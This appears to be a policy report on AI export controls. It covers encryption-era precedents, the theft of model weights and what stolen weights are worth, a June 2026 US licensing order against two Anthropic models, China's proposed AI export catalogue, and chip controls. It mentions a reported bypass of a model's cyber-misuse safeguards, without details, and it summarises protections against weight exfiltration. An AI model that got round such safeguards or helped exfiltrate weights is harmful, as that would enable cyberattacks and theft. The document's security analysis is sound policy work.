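The AI Diffusion Rule lists among its legal foundations a 1996 executive order that moved commercial encryption software to the Commerce Department's control. Until then, the United States classed such software as a munition, and the State Department licensed its export. For mass-market programs, the department readily approved only weak encryption, generally with 40-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. Netscape made a strong version of its browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else.

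Progress in computing soon made this threshold obsolete as well. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a graduate student, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 ordinary workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so trying them all at that speed would have taken about 26 years. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could also buy it outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

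Published code got around the controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away an encryption program called PGP, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in January 1996. Printed books, however, could be exported freely. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a cryptography textbook but not a disk containing the code printed in it. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and two years later volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a newer version to produce a working copy.

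Karn sued and lost in a federal district court in 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, persuaded a district court that source code is speech, and in 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel held by two votes to one that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never happened because the government relaxed the rules. In April 2000 another appeals court ruled for Peter Junger, a law professor, that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

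The government had relented that January, allowing companies to export mass-market encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries that Washington accused of supporting terrorism. Anyone could publish source code online after notifying the government. Some of the damage long outlasted the controls. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using weak keys that developers had added to meet the old export limits.

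BIS avoided repeating the fight over PGP by exempting published weights. If it had restricted them, it might have had a better chance in court than it did with encryption code. The judges who ruled for Bernstein stressed that programmers read and write source code to exchange ideas, and they declined to say that all software is speech. Nobody can read a model's weights that way. But no court has decided whether publishing weights is protected speech, and a developer could argue that researchers share results by publishing weights.

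Weights are also harder to produce and to move than encryption software was. One person could write PGP, while a frontier model needs thousands of chips. Kimi K3's weights would fill about half a billion printed pages at 3,000 characters a page. A government could therefore be more successful at keeping a closed model at home, as long as nobody publishes an equally good one. Good foreign alternatives to frontier models have been arriving within months, whereas in encryption they were already on sale.

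### Why an export licence does not stop theft

A licence requirement affects people who ask for permission, but it does little to deter a spy, who is already breaking the law by copying a model's weights. The AI Diffusion Rule included measures against theft, but they protected copies that companies sent abroad or kept in specially authorised data centres. Those sites had to vet staff, keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave.

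Limiting connection speeds helps protect model weights because the files are so large. A connection of one gigabit per second could carry Kimi K3's weights out in about three and a half hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, the transfer would take six months. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the weights in six months or less, the rule required the operator to restrict it to a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one for sending questions and receiving answers.

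People with permission to hold the weights can also leak them. In February 2023 Meta released its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

RAND published the main study of weight theft, *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues), in 2024. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and introduces the five security levels that RAND later adapted for know-how. Its most urgent recommendations are that companies keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, strengthen the interfaces through which staff and customers use the model, and adopt confidential computing, in which special hardware protects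 the weights even while the chips are using them. To resist the most capable states, RAND thinks companies also need networks completely cut off from the outside, physical limits on how fast data can leave, and new hardware that can run a model without revealing its weights.

The standards that companies have published are lower. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protection with its Claude Opus 4 model, including more than 100 security controls and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic designed this standard to stop most criminals and hackers, but not the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target the company specifically. In its 2025 safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND's level 2, which should stop professional hackers, for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. It recommended higher levels for models that could greatly speed up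 AI research. It added that such measures bring society little benefit unless other developers adopt them too. Otherwise an attacker could steal an equally capable model from a developer with weaker security.

### What stolen weights are worth

One way to value stolen weights is to estimate what the thief would otherwise spend on training. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, both rough assumptions. A training run of 10^26 operations then takes 69 million chip-hours, or about 32,000 chips for three months, and costs about $140 million, not counting experiments, data and salaries. But if methods become three times as efficient each year, training an equally capable model a year later costs only about $46 million, and if someone publishes an equally good model, the thief can get the same capability for free.

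A thief who wants to use the model would value the months before that happens. The gain is roughly

chips available × extra value per chip per month × months until an equal open model appears.

Suppose a model is stolen one month after its release, and open models match it six months after its release. The thief then has five months in which the stolen model is better than any open one. Suppose also that a chip earns $1,000 a month more running the stolen model than running the best open model. These figures are invented.

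| Chips available to the thief | Gain over five months |
|---|---|
| 64 (roughly one copy of a very large model) | $320,000 |
| 1,000 | $5 million |
| 100,000 | $500 million |

RAND's security level 4 should stop a normal state operation, which can spend up to $10 million. On these figures, a theft costing $10 million is profitable only for someone with more than 2,000 chips to run the model on. Controls on chips therefore also reduce the commercial value of stolen weights. A thief could rent chips in another country, but would have to trust the data centre's owner with the stolen file.

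The calculation works less well for a spy agency. An agency that wants to break into a few well-defended networks may need only one copy of the model, and a single success could be worth far more than $1,000 per chip. It could also remove the model's safeguards and search the weights for weaknesses to exploit in the version customers use. A competing laboratory could see all the reasoning the owner hides from customers and use it to train its own model, without fake accounts or the risk of a ban. For that purpose, even a few weeks' head start might be enough.

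The most valuable weights to steal are those of unreleased models. If the thief takes them four months before release, the five months in the example become ten, and every gain in the table doubles. The owner may also be using the model to speed up its own research, in which case the thief can do the same. A company with limited money for security should therefore spend most of it on unreleased models and can relax protection of older ones as open models catch up.

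## The June 2026 order to license access to two Anthropic models

The January 2025 rule on model weights applied to copies of the weights file, so it did not affect people who use a model over the internet. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models. Within hours, none of Anthropic's customers, American or foreign, could use them.

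### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong filters against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer filters, and Anthropic offered it only through its Project Glasswing to a small group of vetted organisations, which used it to defend their software.

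Anthropic received the order at 5.21 pm Washington time in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model to any country or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

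Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening, but its other models kept working. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with an older version, Mythos Preview, also kept their access, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The network company Cisco was one of them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation but could not get access after the order, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*.

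On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use the model (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It did not cover Fable 5. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models.

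| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A small group of vetted organisations |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | More than 100 US companies and agencies |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about foreign partners |

Anthropic announced on 1 July that it had restored access to both models, but only Fable 5 returned to all users. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to more partners in the US and abroad. According to National Law Review, only approved US institutions had access to Mythos 5 in the second half of July.

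### Why using a model counted as an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation. BIS had used them to restrict sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

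Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mondaq. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

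Neither provision settles whether using a model counts as receiving an export. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the provider's servers and only the answer goes to Canada. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that many members thought BIS did not yet have that power.

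The government could argue that access amounts to a transfer because a foreign laboratory can distil a model by asking it enough questions. Anthropic's own complaints about Chinese copying would support this argument. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. That is also laborious but possible, and the regulations still exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The risk of distillation would also be a better reason to limit bulk use than to cut off every foreigner who asks a few questions.

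*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers another theory, that some of the models' answers are themselves controlled technology. An answer might, for example, contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That could justify requiring a licence for dangerous answers, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole. He had also taken a power aimed at particular countries' intelligence services and applied it to the citizens of every country, including close allies.

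The government's legal case was strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that barring these employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

No court has decided these questions. Legion, a US legal-technology company with developers in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

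Anthropic shut out Americans too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's network address shows their rough location but not their citizenship or immigration status. Under the order, an Indian student on a visa in Ohio needed a licence, while an Indian neighbour with permanent residency did not. To tell them apart, Anthropic would have had to check the papers of every user, including the employees of its business customers. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it can collect citizenship data.

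The resellers who supply Chinese laboratories with Claude already get past identity checks, so they could probably have got past these too. The complete shutdown was harder to evade, but only because it applied to Americans too.

### The reported bypass

The government apparently acted because researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against cyber misuse. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, called the danger grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Kessler told the House committee that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risks, but it has not published one.

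In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the bypass narrow and objected to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the government applied the same standard to everyone, because no company can make a model's safeguards perfect.

Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Three of them, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws as Fable 5. Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack on one flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including Haiku 4.5, a small and much older Claude model. If these results are right, the order did not keep the reported abilities from anyone, since an American licence rule for Fable does not stop foreigners from using a Chinese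 model such as Kimi.

Still, the government had grounds for concern beyond the flaws in the report. Fable 5 has the same hacking skill as Mythos 5, but with safeguards restricting its use, so a broader bypass would make that skill available to the general public. No tester had found one by the end of June, but Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. Whether that possibility justified a recall depends on how quickly Anthropic could have detected and stopped the misuse, which outsiders can't easily judge.

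Rozenshtein also raises the possibility of a political motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year over the company's limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly had no plans to place similar restrictions on other companies' models with comparable cyber skills. But two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to Khaleej Times' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

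The order led to stronger safeguards. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases, although it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and computing power for its safety research. If Sacks is right that the company had refused to act, the threat of penalties was necessary to get these results. A targeted demand for a better filter might have achieved the same without a worldwide shutdown.

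### How much the order protected

Americans and foreigners both lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days, so the order gave American users no lead. Only the 26 June exemption for Mythos 5 gave them one, because it let American organisations use the model while foreign partners, most of them allies, were still waiting for it. Rivals and criminals had no authorised access to Mythos 5 to lose, because Anthropic had restricted it from the start.

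The shutdown temporarily stopped competitors from collecting Fable's answers, but they could still copy from Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and continue their own research. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the fourth day of the shutdown. Even if every lost day had set followers back by a full day, the order would have added less than three weeks to their lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related point that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one.

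Nobody has published a figure for Anthropic's lost sales. The company's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). That is about $2.4 billion over 19 days. If Fable would have brought in a tenth of that, and half of those customers switched to an older Claude model at the same price, Anthropic would have lost about $120 million. Both fractions are invented, and the real loss may have been smaller, since Fable had been on sale for only three days and few businesses could have come to depend on it.

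In its lawsuit, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That description is hard to accept in full, because Legion's engineers could have gone back to the Claude model they had used the week before. A company that had built its products around Fable for a year would have had a much stronger complaint. The government could issue the same kind of letter to any AI company at any time. Kessler told Congress that BIS could restrict the models of companies that do not share them with the government before release, according to S&P Global.

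### Allies look for alternatives

The order did more lasting damage to foreign governments' trust in American suppliers. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. At the G7 summit that month, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would also hurt its own AI companies. He and other leaders discussed giving trusted partners access to the best models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

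Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the controls ended, the EU was still seeking access to Mythos and was using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that would benefit if governments sought alternatives to American suppliers, told Axios that governments would work with those suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

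Few countries can build a frontier model. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI. According to National Law Review, France's Mistral is the only company outside those two countries that observers consistently describe as close to the frontier. Many national projects start from someone else's open model instead. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its main national model to a Qwen base.

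*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that such countries negotiate guaranteed access to American models, run some models on their own computers and keep open-weight models as a fallback. No foreign government can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded and has the chips to run. But the developer may stop publishing new versions, and China has considered export restrictions of its own.

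An open-weight fallback is also weaker. In a simulated attack on a company network, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the result better shows what a country would lose without Mythos 5 than without Fable 5, which refuses much of this work. For ordinary programming, the difference in capability may be small enough that some customers would accept it to have a model nobody can withdraw.

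Chinese models were already popular. National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 they handled about 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads, and downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025.

These figures show that many developers are willing to use Chinese models, but not that the June order drove anyone to them. The growth in DeepSeek downloads, for instance, is measured from 17 months before the order. Download counts can also include repeat downloads and models that are never run, and they exclude closed models, which nobody can download. OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, and counting tokens gives cheap bulk work the same weight as expensive work. A better test would compare how much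 foreign and American companies spent on American models before and after June. If the order damaged trust, spending by foreign companies should have grown more slowly afterwards than spending by American ones.

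## China's proposed controls on exporting AI technology

A government that keeps a Chinese open-weight model as a fallback depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish new ones. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed requiring companies to get a licence before sending the most advanced Chinese AI technology abroad. Their announcement, printed in full in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026), also required exporters to register such transfers from that day.

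### What the draft covers

China has kept a catalogue of controlled technologies since 2001. Companies may not export a "prohibited" technology and need a licence to export a "restricted" one. The ministries want to add 40 technologies, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The ministries would prohibit six of the AI technologies and restrict the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

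Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the entries. The prohibitions include software that writes malicious code and keeps changing it to avoid detection, AI agents for defence and core government systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most closely guarded class of data. The restrictions include tools for finding software flaws, some designs for AI and memory chips, methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster, and high-quality translation of Chinese and minority languages.

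One of the restrictions covers the core technology of large models, meaning their weights, source code and architecture as well as methods for training and running them faster. It applies to any model that meets one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export, for example in overall performance, a specialised skill, safety or amount of use.

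The first threshold, 10^26 operations, is the one BIS chose in January 2025, and so far it affects nobody. The largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology. Chinese companies are short of chips, so they build models that use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, for instance, has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time, going by its name. By the formula in the section on the American rule, this model would reach the threshold only after training on about 175 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on.

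The parameter threshold already covers that model and three others, including Kimi K3. It will probably cover many more, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A developer could avoid the threshold by staying just under 2 trillion parameters, but a good model might still be covered if it made a top-ten list. The ministries have not named the rankings they would use, and rankings often differ.

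Unlike a fixed number of operations, a top-ten rule stays current because its standard rises with the frontier. It also stops controlling a model once ten others have overtaken it. Releasing older models this way, like raising the American threshold, makes sense for protecting a lead but not for preventing misuse.

### What counts as an export

Under Chinese regulations, a company exports technology when it moves the technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation. Mondaq's *全球监管变局下中国科技企业出海合规*, a lawyers' guide from July 2025, explains that this includes transfers to a company's own foreign subsidiaries. The guide also described it as unclear whether letting foreigners use a model over the internet was an export, a question the Commerce Ministry has now answered for restricted models.

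| What the Chinese company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through a website, an app or an API | No licence |
| Supplies a lightweight version that runs on the user's device | No licence |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
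| Sells the technology to a foreign buyer | Ordinary licence |

China would therefore control the movement of the technology but not its use, whereas the American order of June 2026 treated use itself as an export. To get an ordinary licence, a company applies to the provincial commerce department before it signs a contract and again afterwards. In 2025, companies with restricted technology rarely applied, partly because the catalogue's descriptions were vague.

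The ministries would exempt technology that is already public, so a foreigner who has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it. The exemption would not cover the first publication of a new model, for which the company would need the automatic licence. The Commerce Ministry says such exports could go ahead almost as soon as the company files. Even so, officials would know of each major release in advance, and could later make approval slower or harder to get. Automatic licences would not be available for prohibited technologies, so a company could not use one to publish a model trained on core data.

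### Registration and the first releases under it

The ministries took comments on the licence requirements until 15 November. The requirements were still a proposal on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026).

The registration duty already applies and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or lets a foreign owner take control of it, and the Commerce Ministry can add other cases. It must state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. The duty also covers transfers that were under way on 16 October. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks officials want the data to help them decide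 what to license. The form has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to publishing model weights.

Chinese companies had a chance to object before the draft appeared. In July, UDN's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」* summarised a Financial Times report that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on foreign downloads of model weights with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Some technology companies warned that the stricter options would slow Chinese AI and make it less competitive. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026), those options included keeping the most capable future models inside China. The October draft is much milder, which suggests that the companies' objections had some effect.

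DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and went ahead with open releases and foreign licensing within a week of the announcement, according to a state broadcaster quoted in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The broadcaster had an interest in showing that the system works, but the releases suggest that registration causes little delay. There is no clear sign yet that Chinese companies are publishing less. ChinaTalk points out that they have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

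### Why a follower would restrict exports

Chinese companies mostly trail the American frontier by some months, and they have benefited from publishing their models' weights. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, writes that open release helped Chinese models catch up in number of users while they still lagged in quality. Export controls would put that success at risk, and observers disagree about why Beijing would want them.

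One explanation is that China now has technology worth protecting. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) took the ministries' addition of battery technologies that year as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura made a similar argument to The Straits Times about the October list, describing AI, solar power and biotechnology as industries where China has a growing edge. Within AI, this explanation fits open models and perhaps methods for getting good results from few chips, but it is a poor explanation for the entries on AI chip design, where China is behind.

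Chinese companies also publish only part of what they know. They usually keep their training data, data-processing methods and training code private, and a foreign competitor could learn a great deal from these even after downloading the weights. The draft would require a licence to hand over much of this private know-how, while leaving publication fairly easy. A company that trails overall can still have methods the leader lacks, so protecting them is reasonable for a follower too.

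China has also used the catalogue as leverage against Washington. Taipei Times' *China to curb some AI tech exports* (2020) reported that the ministries added the technology behind personalised recommendations to the catalogue in August 2020, while the Trump administration was forcing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. A Chinese trade professor then advised ByteDance to consider halting the sale talks. The October draft came four months after the order against Anthropic. But according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, the two governments were making progress in talks on AI safety at the time. State media say the measure is routine and not aimed at any particular country.

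Withholding open models would be a fairly weak threat to Washington. It would hurt American start-ups that build on them, but it would help Anthropic and OpenAI by removing cheap competitors. China has better leverage where foreigners have few other suppliers. On 30 November it announced final controls on certain legged robots. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) linked these controls to China's near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains.

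The desire to keep companies from leaving explains more of the rules already in force. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. Until then, local officials had given lawyers different answers about whether a takeover counted as a technology export. A company must now register any change that puts a listed technology under foreign control, and ChinaTalk expects such deals to need an export licence once the catalogue is final.

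*China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, a commentary in the state-media outlet Global Times, blames American investment restrictions for pushing Chinese start-ups abroad. It mentions an AI video company that closed its Shenzhen business and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. The registration duty could apply to the transfer of that company's technology, but it would do less to keep the staff, since none of the three cases the ministries listed covers an engineer who simply takes a job abroad.

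The Commerce Ministry says the controls are for safety, because criminals or other hostile groups could use AI-written malware against power grids, defence companies or government systems. That is a good reason for the entries on malicious code and flaw-finding tools, but it does not explain the treatment of general models. Automatic licences for publishing weights would be a strange choice if the main aim were to prevent misuse, because anyone can download a published model and remove its safeguards.

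These motives are compatible, and different officials may hold different ones. The draft best fits a government that wants to stop foreigners from buying Chinese companies and their private methods, and wants to be able to restrict open models later. Thorbecke similarly argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it could cut off the supply, although it is not doing so.

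### If Chinese companies published less

Raschka's December lags, 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon's Ergo, give a rough idea of what would happen to the measured gap between open and closed models. If Chinese controls delayed open releases by *d* days, and Ergo was the best alternative, then

lag of the best open model = the smaller of 93 + *d* and 177.

A delay of 30 days would widen the gap to 123 days. With any delay beyond 84 days, including a complete ban, the gap would be 177 days, nearly twice the present one. These estimates assume other developers carry on as before. They might fall further behind without Chinese models and papers to learn from, or they might speed up because they would have more customers. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that Nvidia and others are already working to expand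 the supply of open models.

By the same figures, the harm to foreign users would be limited. A company that could no longer get new Chinese models would keep the ones it had, and after about three months an alternative would match the newest of them. From then on, the company would be about three months behind where it would otherwise have been. The loss would be greater for anyone who needs a model of a particular size or price, or one that handles a particular language well. National projects built on Qwen, like those in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, would also have to redo some of their work on a new base model.

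Foreigners could still use new Chinese models over the internet, so those models would continue to compete with American ones for many customers. But without open weights, companies could not run these models on their own machines to keep their data there, and governments could not get a version that no foreign power could switch off.

American laboratories would probably learn a little less, because they would get fewer papers like DeepSeek's on R1 and could not study new Chinese weights to see how a competitor gets by with fewer chips. But they are ahead in most areas and do far more experiments of their own. Chan thinks cheap Chinese models threaten the prices that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on to pay for their data centres, so increased sales might well make up for the lost knowledge. Smaller American developers would fare worse, since many of them start from Chinese weights and cannot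 afford to train a comparable model.

The controls would also hurt other Chinese laboratories. A company cannot publish weights on the open internet for Chinese users only, so keeping a model from foreigners would also keep it from most of the developer's Chinese competitors. The companies could share methods privately, but as competitors they would have little reason to. Their progress might slow as a result, which would increase the actual American lead as well as the measured one.

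If Chinese companies kept their weights private, it would be harder to distinguish the lag of open models from the lag of Chinese models. The lag of open models could double without any Chinese laboratory getting worse. Researchers could still test the Chinese models through an API, but their questions would go to the developer's servers. CAISI and others who keep their hardest tests secret would have to reveal the questions or leave those models out, so American officials would know less about the foreign models they most want to measure.

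Fewer open models would also make American weights more attractive to steal. If an equally good open model took three months longer to appear, the thief's advantage in the earlier example would last eight months instead of five, and the gain from the theft would rise by 60 per cent.

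## Chips and rented computing power: US controls from 2022 to 2026

A company that downloads or steals a model still needs chips to run it, and far more chips to train the next one. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, and in November 2026 it extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why chips are easier to withhold than files

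Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the fast memory beside each processor comes mainly from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States. All these companies use American technology, so Washington can control most of the world's supply by regulating them.

Unlike files, chips also have to be physically shipped. A smuggler with 100,000 chips has to get them through customs, put them in a building and supply them with as much electricity as a small city uses. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips a Chinese data centre holds from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

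A single large delivery of chips does not meet a developer's needs for long. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, thinks the final training run may take a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model. Experiments, trial models and later training take the rest. After release, the developer also needs chips to run the model for customers, so a company short of chips has to choose between research and sales.

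### From the first controls to the H200

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022. Since then, American companies have typically needed a licence to sell China any chip above certain technical limits (NPR, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, 2026). One of the original limits was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links, in China.

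A year later, BIS replaced the limit on link speed with one on performance density, which is processing performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries because buyers had been routing chips through third countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. From November 2023, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for their operations elsewhere. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this still applied, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

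In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to its export controls. That month's rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and allowed them again in July, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that America should sell Chinese developers enough to keep them dependent on its technology, but not its best, second-best or third-best products.

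In January 2026 the administration loosened the policy on the H200, a much stronger chip. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. It rates chips by total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation.

An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives its total processing performance (TPP), 15,832. Including the number of bits puts chips that do many rough calculations on the same scale as chips that do fewer precise ones. The H200 has the same TPP because it uses the same processor with more memory. The January rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and also limits their memory speed. AMD's MI325X just qualifies at 20,919, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, does not.

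To get a licence, the exporter must show that American buyers will not have to wait longer because of the sale. Its total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half the amount it has shipped to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still presume that the licence should be refused, but the company could rent the same chips there from someone else.

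### The November 2026 rule on renting

By then, renting was a large business. As BIS tightened the controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Renting appeared to be legal. In May 2025 BIS had called training models for Chinese companies a warning sign of possible military use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, but BIS had not required a licence for renting as such.

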